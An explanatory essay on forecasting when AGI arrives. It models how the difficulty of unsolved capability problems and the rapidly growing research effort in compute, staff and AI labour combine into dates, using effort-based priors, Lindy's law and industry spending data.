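# How the difficulty of AI capability problems, and the investment in them, affect when AGI arrives

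## What it means for a capability problem to be hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. Some guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers, expect it in two years, and others expect it in twenty.

Much of the disagreement concerns capability problems, which are things AI systems cannot yet do and that more spending on the same methods will not solve without new research. The usual example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a human employee does. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says researchers still have to solve it, along with memory and reliable reasoning. He nevertheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The AI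 researcher Andrej Karpathy also thinks the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult", but when Patel interviewed him in October 2025, he put AGI a decade away.

The number of people working on a capability problem can change, and so can their funding and computing power. What the problem's difficulty implies about the date of AGI depends first on what "hard" means.

### Effort, ignorance and past failure

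People call a problem hard when solving it takes a great deal of work. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* makes this sense exact by giving each problem a difficulty, D. The problem stays wholly unsolved until people have put D resources into it, and then it is solved. Giving a laptop to every child is hard in this sense, and one could estimate fairly well what it would take. For AI research the relevant resource is effort, which consists of researchers, compute (computing power) and the labour of AI systems, adjusted for quality. A problem's difficulty is then the total effort needed to solve it, and effort per year is the rate at which a field works towards that total.

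The model is crude, as Cotton-Barratt grants. Resources are not all alike, and researchers get lucky or unlucky. Success also tends to come in degrees rather than at a single threshold. Patel, for example, expects AI companies to release a broken early version of continual learning well before anything that learns as a human does. A reader of the essay pointed out that some problems have no solution at all, and Cotton-Barratt replied that the model does assume a solvable problem. This matters less for many capability problems, because people can already do what the AI would have to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, makes this argument about learning from little data in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Humans learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems use, he argues, so it must be possible. But that doesn't show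 how much effort it would take to get a machine to do the same.

"Hard" can also mean that nobody knows how to begin. Patel wrote in June 2025 that he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into existing models. Such a remark reflects what people know at the time and doesn't measure the difficulty, and one good idea can suddenly make it false. We also can't infer from it how much work would remain after someone had the idea. Patel's own example is training a model on math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. This sounds simple in retrospect, but by his count it took two years of engineering, debugging and discarding alternatives to get from GPT-4 to o1, the first OpenAI model built on that idea. For other problems, finding the idea may turn out to be nearly all of the work.

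Not knowing how to solve a problem therefore makes its difficulty, D, uncertain but not necessarily large. Cotton-Barratt thinks we do not know, even to the nearest power of ten, how difficult it is to build an economical fusion reactor or to prove the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Progress on parts of such a problem is a poor guide to the difficulty of the whole, since one sub-question may account for essentially all of it.

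How long a problem has gone unsolved depends on how much effort people have put into it as well as on how hard it is. Suppose three people worked on a question for fifty years without success. That is 150 researcher-years, which a team of 300 would match in six months. Their failure shows that D is greater than the effort spent so far, but this lower bound can't be calculated from the problem's age alone.

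The record of mathematical conjectures is also selective. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used how long conjectures stayed open as a possible guide to open theoretical problems in AI, but cautioned that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that especially hard conjectures may be better known. These biases do not all skew the estimate in the same direction, so one cannot correct for them by adding or subtracting a few decades.

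Only the first sense, then, gives a quantity that belongs to the problem and that one can set against the work going into it. If effort runs at a constant E per year and adds up without loss, the time to a solution is

T = D / E.

More people can finish a job sooner without making it any easier. Suppose a 100,000-word book has to be at the printer's tomorrow morning, and a careful proofreader covers 2,000 words an hour. One proofreader would need fifty hours, which is more than a working week. Ten proofreaders with 10,000 words each would finish in five hours, the same evening, but the book would still take fifty hours of work in total.

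Proofreading is unusually easy to divide among people. Research is harder to divide because some steps have to wait for others, and ten people may all pursue the same wrong idea. How much faster research goes with extra effort is an empirical question, but we can ask it only if we don't treat difficulty as a number of years.

### From a hard problem to a late date

The argument that runs from difficulty to a late date has a simple form. Let X be some capability problem.

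1. AGI needs X.
2. X is hard.
3. So AGI is far off.

X may be continual learning, or it may be a "new paradigm" to replace large language models (the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude), as in the version of the argument that Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes and rejects. X can also be a collection of things. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that humans have few of them so far. He concludes only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, which is a weaker claim than the third line above.

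As it stands the argument does not go through. "Hard" in the second line is about effort, or ignorance, or past failure, while "far off" in the third is about years. To get from one to the other, a person who makes the argument has to hold at least three further things:

4. Effort on X will not rise much.
5. No workaround exists.
6. X will take longer than everything else AGI needs.

The premise about effort is the value of E in D / E. Anyone who goes from "this is very hard" to "this will take decades" has assumed a value for E, probably the recent level of effort if they have not thought about it. That assumption may be right, but it is a forecast about budgets, hiring and how useful AI systems will be in research, and studying X will not settle it.

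A workaround is a way to reach the same practical result without solving the problem as first stated. Chess is the classic example. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* recounts that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master "thinking" before it could play chess, since the only known chess players were people. Programmers then built decent chess programs by methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. These methods avoided the supposed requirement for playing chess, but they brought AGI no nearer. A workaround for X counts against the argument only if it delivers whatever AGI needed X for.

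The sixth premise is easier to misread. If researchers attack all the necessary problems side by side, AGI arrives when they have solved the last of them:

date of AGI = the later of (date of X, date of everything else).

Suppose problem X would be solved in 2032 and the other problems AGI requires in 2036. AGI would then arrive in 2036, even if a breakthrough solved X in 2029 or a setback delayed X until 2035. Someone who argues that AGI is far off because X is hard could be right that it is far off, but the difficulty of X would not be the reason. People who infer a date for AGI from the difficulty of X, or who expect each extra year X takes to delay AGI by a year, are assuming X will be the last problem solved.

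Both camps leave premises unstated. Tsvi wrote his side of the debate to complain that people who expect AGI soon will not spell theirs out. He reconstructs their argument as saying that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, so current research programmes will soon produce systems that succeed at truly novel ones. He asks what justifies that induction. Abram, his opponent in the exchange, answers that researchers who fail at a capability problem can try again as often as they like. He adds that systems with basic limitations might still be good enough to speed up work on those limitations. In the terms used here, Abram's second reply rejects the premise about effort by counting AI labour as part of E.

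### What counts as AGI

Whether AGI needs a particular capability depends in part on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and tests for it with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Hassabis has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If AGI is defined by Chollet's measure, it needs to learn efficiently almost by definition, whereas Hassabis's wording leaves open whether a system could do the tasks some other way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all three formulations, arguing that human cognition is not itself general.

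The meaning of "AGI" has also shifted since it was a term for technical papers, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has claimed that recent models already amount to AGI, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. By his usage, AGI has already arrived. A forecast of AGI therefore means little without a definition of the term.

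Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that AI could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress in the underlying systems stalled. If so, AI could be transformative while X is still unsolved. Patel disagrees because such systems would not learn on the job.

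### From an obstacle to more time

The other argument to examine concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Not everyone uses the term so broadly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) keeps it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that on the loosest usage almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify, and they prefer narrower terms:

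- *R&D automatability*: AI can make technological improvements on its own at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some input runs short. Below, "strong RSI" (recursive self-improvement) means roughly their self-sustaining acceleration, the stage at which AI's work on improving AI makes progress faster and faster. The baseline pace is the speed of AI progress without further acceleration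 of that kind.

A bottleneck is the input or unsolved problem that limits progress while the others are plentiful. Anthropic reports that once its AI system Claude was writing most of the code, human review of that code began to slow the work down. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle in computer science that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. For RSI, Cunningham and colleagues discuss shortages of human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI systems that do research.

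Many people would welcome such a shortage. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI-governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for real-world data could drag out an AI takeoff by several years. The article observes that for people who fear a very fast one, bottlenecks on RSI would come as a relief. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. Strong RSI faces an obstacle.
2. The obstacle will delay strong RSI or slow it down.
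3. So the world has more time before AGI.

"More time" can mean a longer window or a longer final interval. The window is the time from now until AGI. The final interval is the last part of the window, from the start of strong RSI until AGI. If strong RSI begins nine years from now and AGI arrives a year later, the window is ten years long and the final interval is one year long.

People often speak of the window and the final interval together. Transformer illustrates the relief over bottlenecks with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. He pushed his forecast back by a few years and likened the change to hearing "a better prognosis" from a doctor, though he later brought the forecast forward again by 11 months. His remark was about his timelines as a whole, and so about the window. An obstacle to RSI first affects when the final interval starts and how long it lasts. The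 argument therefore has its own unstated premise, that delaying or prolonging the final interval lengthens the window by an amount that matters.

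## How growing effort turns difficulty into a date

The formula T = D / E holds only while yearly effort stays constant. Effort on AI is growing, because the leading companies add computing power and staff every year. The time needed to solve a hard problem therefore depends on how fast effort grows and how long the growth lasts.

Suppose for now that we know D exactly. We can then measure progress towards a solution on an effort clock, which counts effort instead of calendar years. The examples below assume that doubling the effort doubles the clock's speed, though in practice the gain is usually smaller.

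### The formula for growing effort

Let effort start at E₀ units a year and grow at a steady rate g. After t years it runs at

E₀ × e^(gt)

units a year, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If effort doubles every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Adding up all the effort from the start until year T gives the area under this curve:

E₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) / g.

The solution comes when this total equals D. To find T, we set the expression equal to D, multiply both sides by g, divide by E₀ and add 1:

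e^(gT) = 1 + gD / E₀.

The left side is the factor by which yearly effort has grown by the time researchers solve the problem. Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by g turns that factor into a number of years:

T = ln(1 + gD / E₀) / g.

Because difficulty is now inside a logarithm, making a hard problem ten times harder adds roughly the time that effort takes to grow tenfold, rather than multiplying the wait by ten. When g is close to zero, the formula gives almost exactly D / E₀, as it should, since effort is then nearly constant.

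The table shows the number of years to a solution when effort starts at one unit a year.

| Difficulty | Constant effort | Effort doubles every year | Effort doubles every year until year 5, then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.4 | 35 |

If effort doubles every year, a problem that is ten times harder takes only about 3.3 years longer to solve, because later years contribute much more work than earlier ones. Slightly more than half of the work happens in the final year before the solution.

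Because effort keeps growing, projecting the average rate of past progress forward overestimates how long the remaining work will take. On the problem with a difficulty of 100, researchers do about 45 units of work in the first five years, an average of nine a year. The remaining 55 units take a little over one year, rather than the six they would take at that average rate.

Extra effort at the start also saves less time when effort is growing. If effort is constant, doubling it cuts the wait for the same problem from 100 years to 50. If effort doubles every year, starting with two units instead of one brings the solution forward by only about a year, from 6.1 years to 5.2, because the field would have reached two units a year later anyway.

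### When the growth stops

No input can double forever, so in the last column of the table growth stops after five years, when effort has reached 32 units a year and the accumulated total is about 45. This doesn't affect problems with a difficulty below 45, because researchers have already solved them. The problem of difficulty 100 needs another 55 units, which take 1.7 years at the new constant rate, and the problem of difficulty 1,000 needs another 955, which take thirty years.

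Beyond that point, difficulty again adds time at a fixed rate, now one year for every 32 units. The date when a very hard problem is solved therefore depends heavily on when growth ends. If effort doubled every year for six years instead of five, the problem of difficulty 1,000 would take about 20 years instead of 35, while the problem of difficulty 100 would be solved only about seven months sooner.

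According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, some people inside AI companies have reasoned about AGI in much this way. They think AGI may come soon, during the present rapid purchase of chips. If it doesn't, they expect growth in compute to slow after about 2030, because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars, and many years of smaller improvements to follow. The post describes this split into two clusters of dates as a bit overstated. Still, it shows that a forecast of "several decades" usually needs both a hard problem and a reason for effort to stop growing before researchers solve it.

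### How fast effort is growing

Published growth figures for AI mostly measure money or chips, and research uses only part of either. Cunningham and colleagues count three inputs to research effort: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that help with the research. They average the three inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. One could instead subtract the change in input prices from the growth of total research spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

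The largest spending figures are the least direct measures of research effort. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has fitted a trend to the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts such spending by the large cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Much of this equipment serves customers or selects what people see on social media.

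Spending by the AI companies themselves is a somewhat closer measure of research effort. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This money also pays for compute to serve customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. The share was higher in 2024, so research compute grew more slowly than the total.

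The most often quoted measure of research effort is the compute used to train the largest language models, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But Cunningham and colleagues note that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

Growth in total staff overstates the growth in researchers. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 in 2026, but Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the hiring to a push to sell to businesses. Epoch AI also found that sales and related work was the largest category of job openings at OpenAI and Anthropic.

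AI labour is growing fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) has recently doubled about every month, when valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI labour still takes a small share of research spending, so they assume for now that total research effort triples each year. They stress how uncertain their inputs are.

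| Measure | Growth | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of five large companies (Epoch AI) | about 70% a year | Spending, for all purposes |
| Compute spending of Anthropic and OpenAI (Epoch AI) | 4 times and 3 times a year | Spending, on research and on customers |
| Computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | about 2.5 times a year since 2024 | Capacity, for all users |
| OpenAI's compute (Epoch AI) | about 4 times a year, 2023–2025 | Capacity, about half for research in 2025 |
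| Staff of leading AI companies (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023–2025 | People, including sales staff |
| AI research effort (Cunningham and colleagues) | about 3 times a year | Research effort, as a rough assumption |

The delay depends a good deal on how effort is measured. A problem that is ten times harder takes about 2.1 years longer to solve if effort triples every year, and 4.3 years longer if effort grows by 70% a year. These rates are for AI research as a whole, and effort on a single capability problem grows as fast only if that problem keeps its share of the total.

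### Limits on further growth

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry partly because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that they had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

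Revenue growth runs into a similar limit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. The update calls this calculation very naive and does not offer it as a forecast. Either growth slows within those six years, or AI will have reshaped the economy, which could then pay for far more research than it can today.

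Capital could run short sooner. Epoch AI finds that the operating cash flow of the five companies in its trend grows by about 23% a year, while their capital expenditure grows by 70%. If those trends continue, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date differs by company and for Microsoft it would be 2028. Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) was $1.2 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). All five companies are still profitable, but to keep increasing their investment they would have to draw on savings, borrow or issue shares.

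So far lenders seem willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This is good evidence about the next year or two, but it comes from a single company whose revenue was rising very fast. It is much weaker evidence on whether lenders would fund an industry that had to double a trillion-dollar budget.

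Chips, energy and politics may also slow the growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of opposition from residents, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

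Wall Street analysts expect spending to roughly level off. The consensus forecast that Vanguard charts has the large cloud companies spending about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same in each year to 2030. Effort would still grow, unlike in the worked example's plateau, because companies would keep adding chips every year and each new generation gives more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI puts that improvement at about 30% a year. If effort eventually grew at only that rate, making a problem ten times harder would delay its solution by nearly nine years, compared with about two at the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for today.

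### How a compute slowdown would move forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates such delays for a widely used measure of AI progress. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it completes half of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

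In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Improvements in A come from experiments. In its simplest form, where twice the compute for experiments gives twice the speed of research, the equation for those improvements is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E,

where E is experimental compute in suitable units and β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. This is an effort clock too. The equation implies that A^β rises by βE a year, so getting from one level of efficiency to a higher one takes a fixed amount of accumulated experimental compute, however many years researchers spread it over.

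Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves too. They apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI systems that complete month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after fast growth ends, as with the problem of difficulty 1,000 in the table.

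To check the model, they compared larger and smaller versions of the language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

Their result depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the only input limiting research. They show that adding human labour changes little if hiring slows along with compute growth. But if AI labour kept improving while compute growth slowed, the delay would be shorter. The assumption also rules out any strong RSI driven by better algorithms alone.

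More recent data weaken the link between compute and time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, in METR's early 2026 update, time horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, or growing about tenfold a year, though companies' compute spending was growing no faster than before. The post attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could expand this quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. The post predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027 as the room for such rapid expansion runs out.

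If the faster pace held through 2027 instead, AI systems would reach time horizons of about six months by early 2028, according to the post. They could then complete month-long tasks before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, and the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculate for that milestone would largely disappear. Milestones well beyond six months would still come after the slowdown.

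## Estimating the date when the difficulty is unknown

The calculations so far took the difficulty, D, as given, but nobody knows D for an unsolved capability problem. We can instead assign probabilities to the possible values of D, remove the values that past failure has ruled out, and use the growth of effort to convert the remaining values into dates.

### Spreading probability over powers of ten

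Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* does the first two steps, using its threshold model of difficulty. He has in mind problems so obscure that we would not give more than about 30% to D lying between any number and ten times that number. For these he suggests a log-uniform prior. A prior is the set of probabilities we hold before seeing the evidence, and "log-uniform" means that equal ratios are equally likely, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

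log(z/x) / log(y/x).

With x = 1 and y = 10,000, the chance of success is one half by 100 units and three quarters by 1,000 units.

Now suppose researchers spend 100 units and fail. That rules out every difficulty below 100, and the remaining probability spreads over the range from 100 to 10,000. The lower limit in the formula is now 100, so the chance of success by a total of 1,000 units is

log(1,000/100) / log(10,000/100) = 1/2.

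After the failure, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches 1,000 units is 50%, down from 75%. If total effort doubles every two years, it takes 6.6 years to grow from 100 to 1,000 units, so that is the median wait.

The weak point of this estimate is y, the worst case, which nobody knows. But an error in y changes the median date fairly little. If y were a million instead of 10,000, researchers would reach even odds at 10,000 units, 13.3 years from now. A worst case a hundred times worse therefore adds less than seven years to the median.

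Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which the log-uniform distribution is wrong. A project may include a large, predictable chore, so that even with luck it takes at least, say, 1,000 units to finish. Or people may already know a slow method that is sure to work at 100,000 units, so much of the probability is concentrated at that figure.

### The Pareto prior and Lindy's law

His other prior has no upper limit. If we have no idea even of the scale of the difficulty, the probabilities should not depend on the units we measure it in, and that leads to a Pareto distribution. After z units of failed effort, the chance that the problem is still unsolved at some larger total z' is

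P(D > z' | D > z) = (z/z')^α.

The number α sets how fast the probability of continued failure falls as effort grows. With α = 1, doubling the total effort gives a 50% chance of success. After z units of effort without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, which shrinks as z grows.

Scott Alexander made a calculation of this kind on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, with α = 1 and with years in place of effort. He called it Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He was answering people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was then nine years old. The chance that an equally large advance is more than nine years away is therefore 9/(9+9), or 50%, and the chance that it is more than three years away is 9/(9+3), or 75%.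 That leaves a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

Setting α = 1 means assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in the whole wait. There is then a one-in-four chance that at least three quarters of the wait is over, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third as long as the time already passed.

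Lindy's law is compatible with values of α other than 1. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power law of this kind by assuming that average remaining life is proportional to age. If the average remaining wait equals the time already passed, the derivation gives α = 2, and the median remaining wait after nine years is 3.7 years. With α = 1, extremely long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite, so Alexander's nine years can only be a median.

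### The same calculation on the effort clock

A Lindy calculation in years counts a year of work in 2017 the same as a year of work in 2026. That would be right if effort had stayed constant. To allow for growth, let total accumulated effort be z today and let it grow at rate g, so that after t years it is z × e^(gt). Putting this into the Pareto formula gives

P(still unsolved after t years) = (z / (z × e^(gt)))^α = e^(−αgt).

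The present total, z, cancels out, leaving an exponential distribution with a constant hazard of αg a year (the hazard is the rate at which success arrives, given that it has not arrived yet). The mean wait is 1/(αg) and the median is ln 2/(αg). If α = 1 and total effort doubles every two years, g is about 0.35, so the median wait is 2 years, the mean is 2.9 years, and the chance of success in any one year is 29%.

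Alexander's median was nine years with the same α. The estimates differ only because Alexander's measures elapsed time in calendar years, while this one measures total effort. Two more years add less than a quarter to the nine that have passed since the transformer, but if total effort doubles every two years, the next two years will bring as much work as has been done on the problem so far.

Under the Lindy calculation, nine more years without success would raise the median wait to eighteen years. If the calculation uses effort instead of time, the median wait would still be two years, because the increase in effort would exactly offset the lower chance of success per unit of effort.

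They offset each other only while effort keeps growing. Suppose total effort has doubled every two years for a long time, and yearly effort then stops growing. For α = 1, the chance that the problem is still unsolved s years later becomes 1/(1 + gs). The median wait rises only from 2 years to 2.9, but the time needed for a 90% chance of success rises from 6.6 years to 26. As before, the end of growth matters most for very hard problems.

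One reason to doubt that α is as high as 1 is that the same forecast made in 2017, with total effort doubling every two years, would have given only a 4% chance that no comparable advance would arrive by 2026. Alexander's calculation assumes that none did. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute a forecast, and people apply these models to problems because those problems are still open. But a smaller α would make the outcome much less surprising.

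### What old conjectures suggest about α

Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from first principles and suggests estimating it from problems that people have solved. The best-recorded of these are mathematical conjectures. When AI Impacts counted both solved and open conjectures, the share still open fell roughly exponentially with age, halving every 117 years, which means that about 0.6% of the open conjectures were solved each year. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60, and could not reject a steady rate of 1% a year.

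If effort grows exponentially at rate g, the effort clock predicts a steady yearly hazard of αg. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by about 2% a year, as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. At that growth rate, a hazard of 1% gives α = 0.5, and one of 0.6% gives α = 0.3. A forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, similarly infers roughly logarithmic returns from the conjectures, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of what is left. Its own examples assume a 10% chance of success per doubling, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15.

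The table gives the median wait for each value. In the column for constant effort, the problem has been open for nine years.

| α | Chance of success per doubling of total effort | Constant effort | Total effort doubles every two years | Total effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 years | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27 years | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.3 | 19% | 82 years | 6.7 years | 2.1 years |
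| 0.15 | 10% | about 900 years | 13 years | 4.2 years |

Alexander's figures are an upper bound only for the higher values of α. He calls them a useful upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast, but if total effort doubles every two years, the median passes nine years once α falls below about 0.22.

The conjectures are weak evidence for any particular α. As Hisano and Sornette acknowledge, the number of mathematicians probably grew faster than world population, and faster growth would make α smaller. They also think the list lacks many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, and including those would make α larger.

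A more basic difficulty is that the number of conjectures also grew by about 2% a year. If conjectures increased as fast as mathematicians, each may have received about the same effort every year. The steady rate would then be evidence against the Pareto prior, which predicts that under constant effort the yearly chance of success falls the longer attempts fail. Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data are too few, and the conditions too changeable, for a meaningful result.

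They nevertheless offered a best guess of 41% that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The figure matches a 1% chance per year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 most of those years had passed without a proof, and the same rate gives 11% for the twelve that remained. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

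More recent events show that a historical yearly rate means little once the effort changes. In August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three of the many conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. This followed other results by AI systems, which many mathematicians have called a phase transition. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complains that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. The half-life of 117 years was measured when people did all the work, so it is no guide to problems that attract this kind of attention. We also can't estimate a new α from these successes without knowing how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve.

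### Whether later ideas are harder to find

These waits may all be too short, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The Pareto prior partly accounts for this, since the chance of success per unit of effort falls as α/z, but it omits the possibility that the next idea belongs to a harder class than the last. If total effort doubles every two years, needing ten times the effort adds 6.6 years.

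Whole fields seem to behave in roughly this way. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. If the difficulties are spread over many powers of ten, each doubling of resources solves about as many problems as the one before. A field whose resources grow exponentially then produces results at a steady rate. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. The rate of American drug approvals has also stayed roughly constant while spending on them grew exponentially. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also reports steady growth.

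Alexander relies on the same pattern when he replies that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances about constant. If so, having already made the easiest discoveries is no reason to expect the next paradigm to take longer than the last one. There is also no reason to expect it sooner unless AI effort is growing faster than effort in a research field normally does, as it is at least for now.

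AGI may also require several new ideas. If it requires three that researchers can only discover in sequence, each with the same constant hazard, the mean wait triples from 2.9 years to 8.7. Alexander's calculation covers a single new paradigm, so it does not apply if many ideas are missing, as Tsvi expects.

### Which effort counts

Forecasts based on calendar time depend heavily on the start date. Counting from 2017 gives a median of nine years, and counting from 2010 gives sixteen. The start date hardly matters for forecasts based on cumulative effort, because early effort was so small. If total effort has been doubling every two years, leaving out everything before 2017 removes only 4% of it and lowers the median from 2 years to 1.9.

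It matters much more whether the effort is aimed at the problem. Most of what AI companies spend on research has little to do with continual learning, for example. A small share doesn't lengthen the estimate as long as it stays constant, because z cancels out and only the growth rate remains. A problem that always gets 1% of the effort has the same hazard as one that always gets half of it. (The problem with the smaller share has gone unsolved for far fewer units of work, so the prior makes it look easier.) But if total effort triples every year while the problem's share falls by a third each year, effort on that problem only doubles annually. If effort on the problem doesn't grow at all, the column for constant effort applies, where the median is nine years at best.

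### A hard problem or a bad approach

Some approaches cannot work, no matter how much effort people put into them. This contradicts our assumption so far that every unit of effort brings the solution nearer.

Suppose total effort doubles every two years, and we are 80% sure that the main approach can solve the problem, with α = 1 if it can. The chance of success in the first year is then 23%, compared with 29% if we were certain the approach could work. If total effort quadruples over four years without success, our confidence in the approach should fall to 50%, because failure was certain if the approach cannot work and had a one-in-four chance if it can. The chance of success in the next year is then 15%. Long failure under growing effort therefore lowers the estimate, whereas it would make no difference if we were certain the approach could work.

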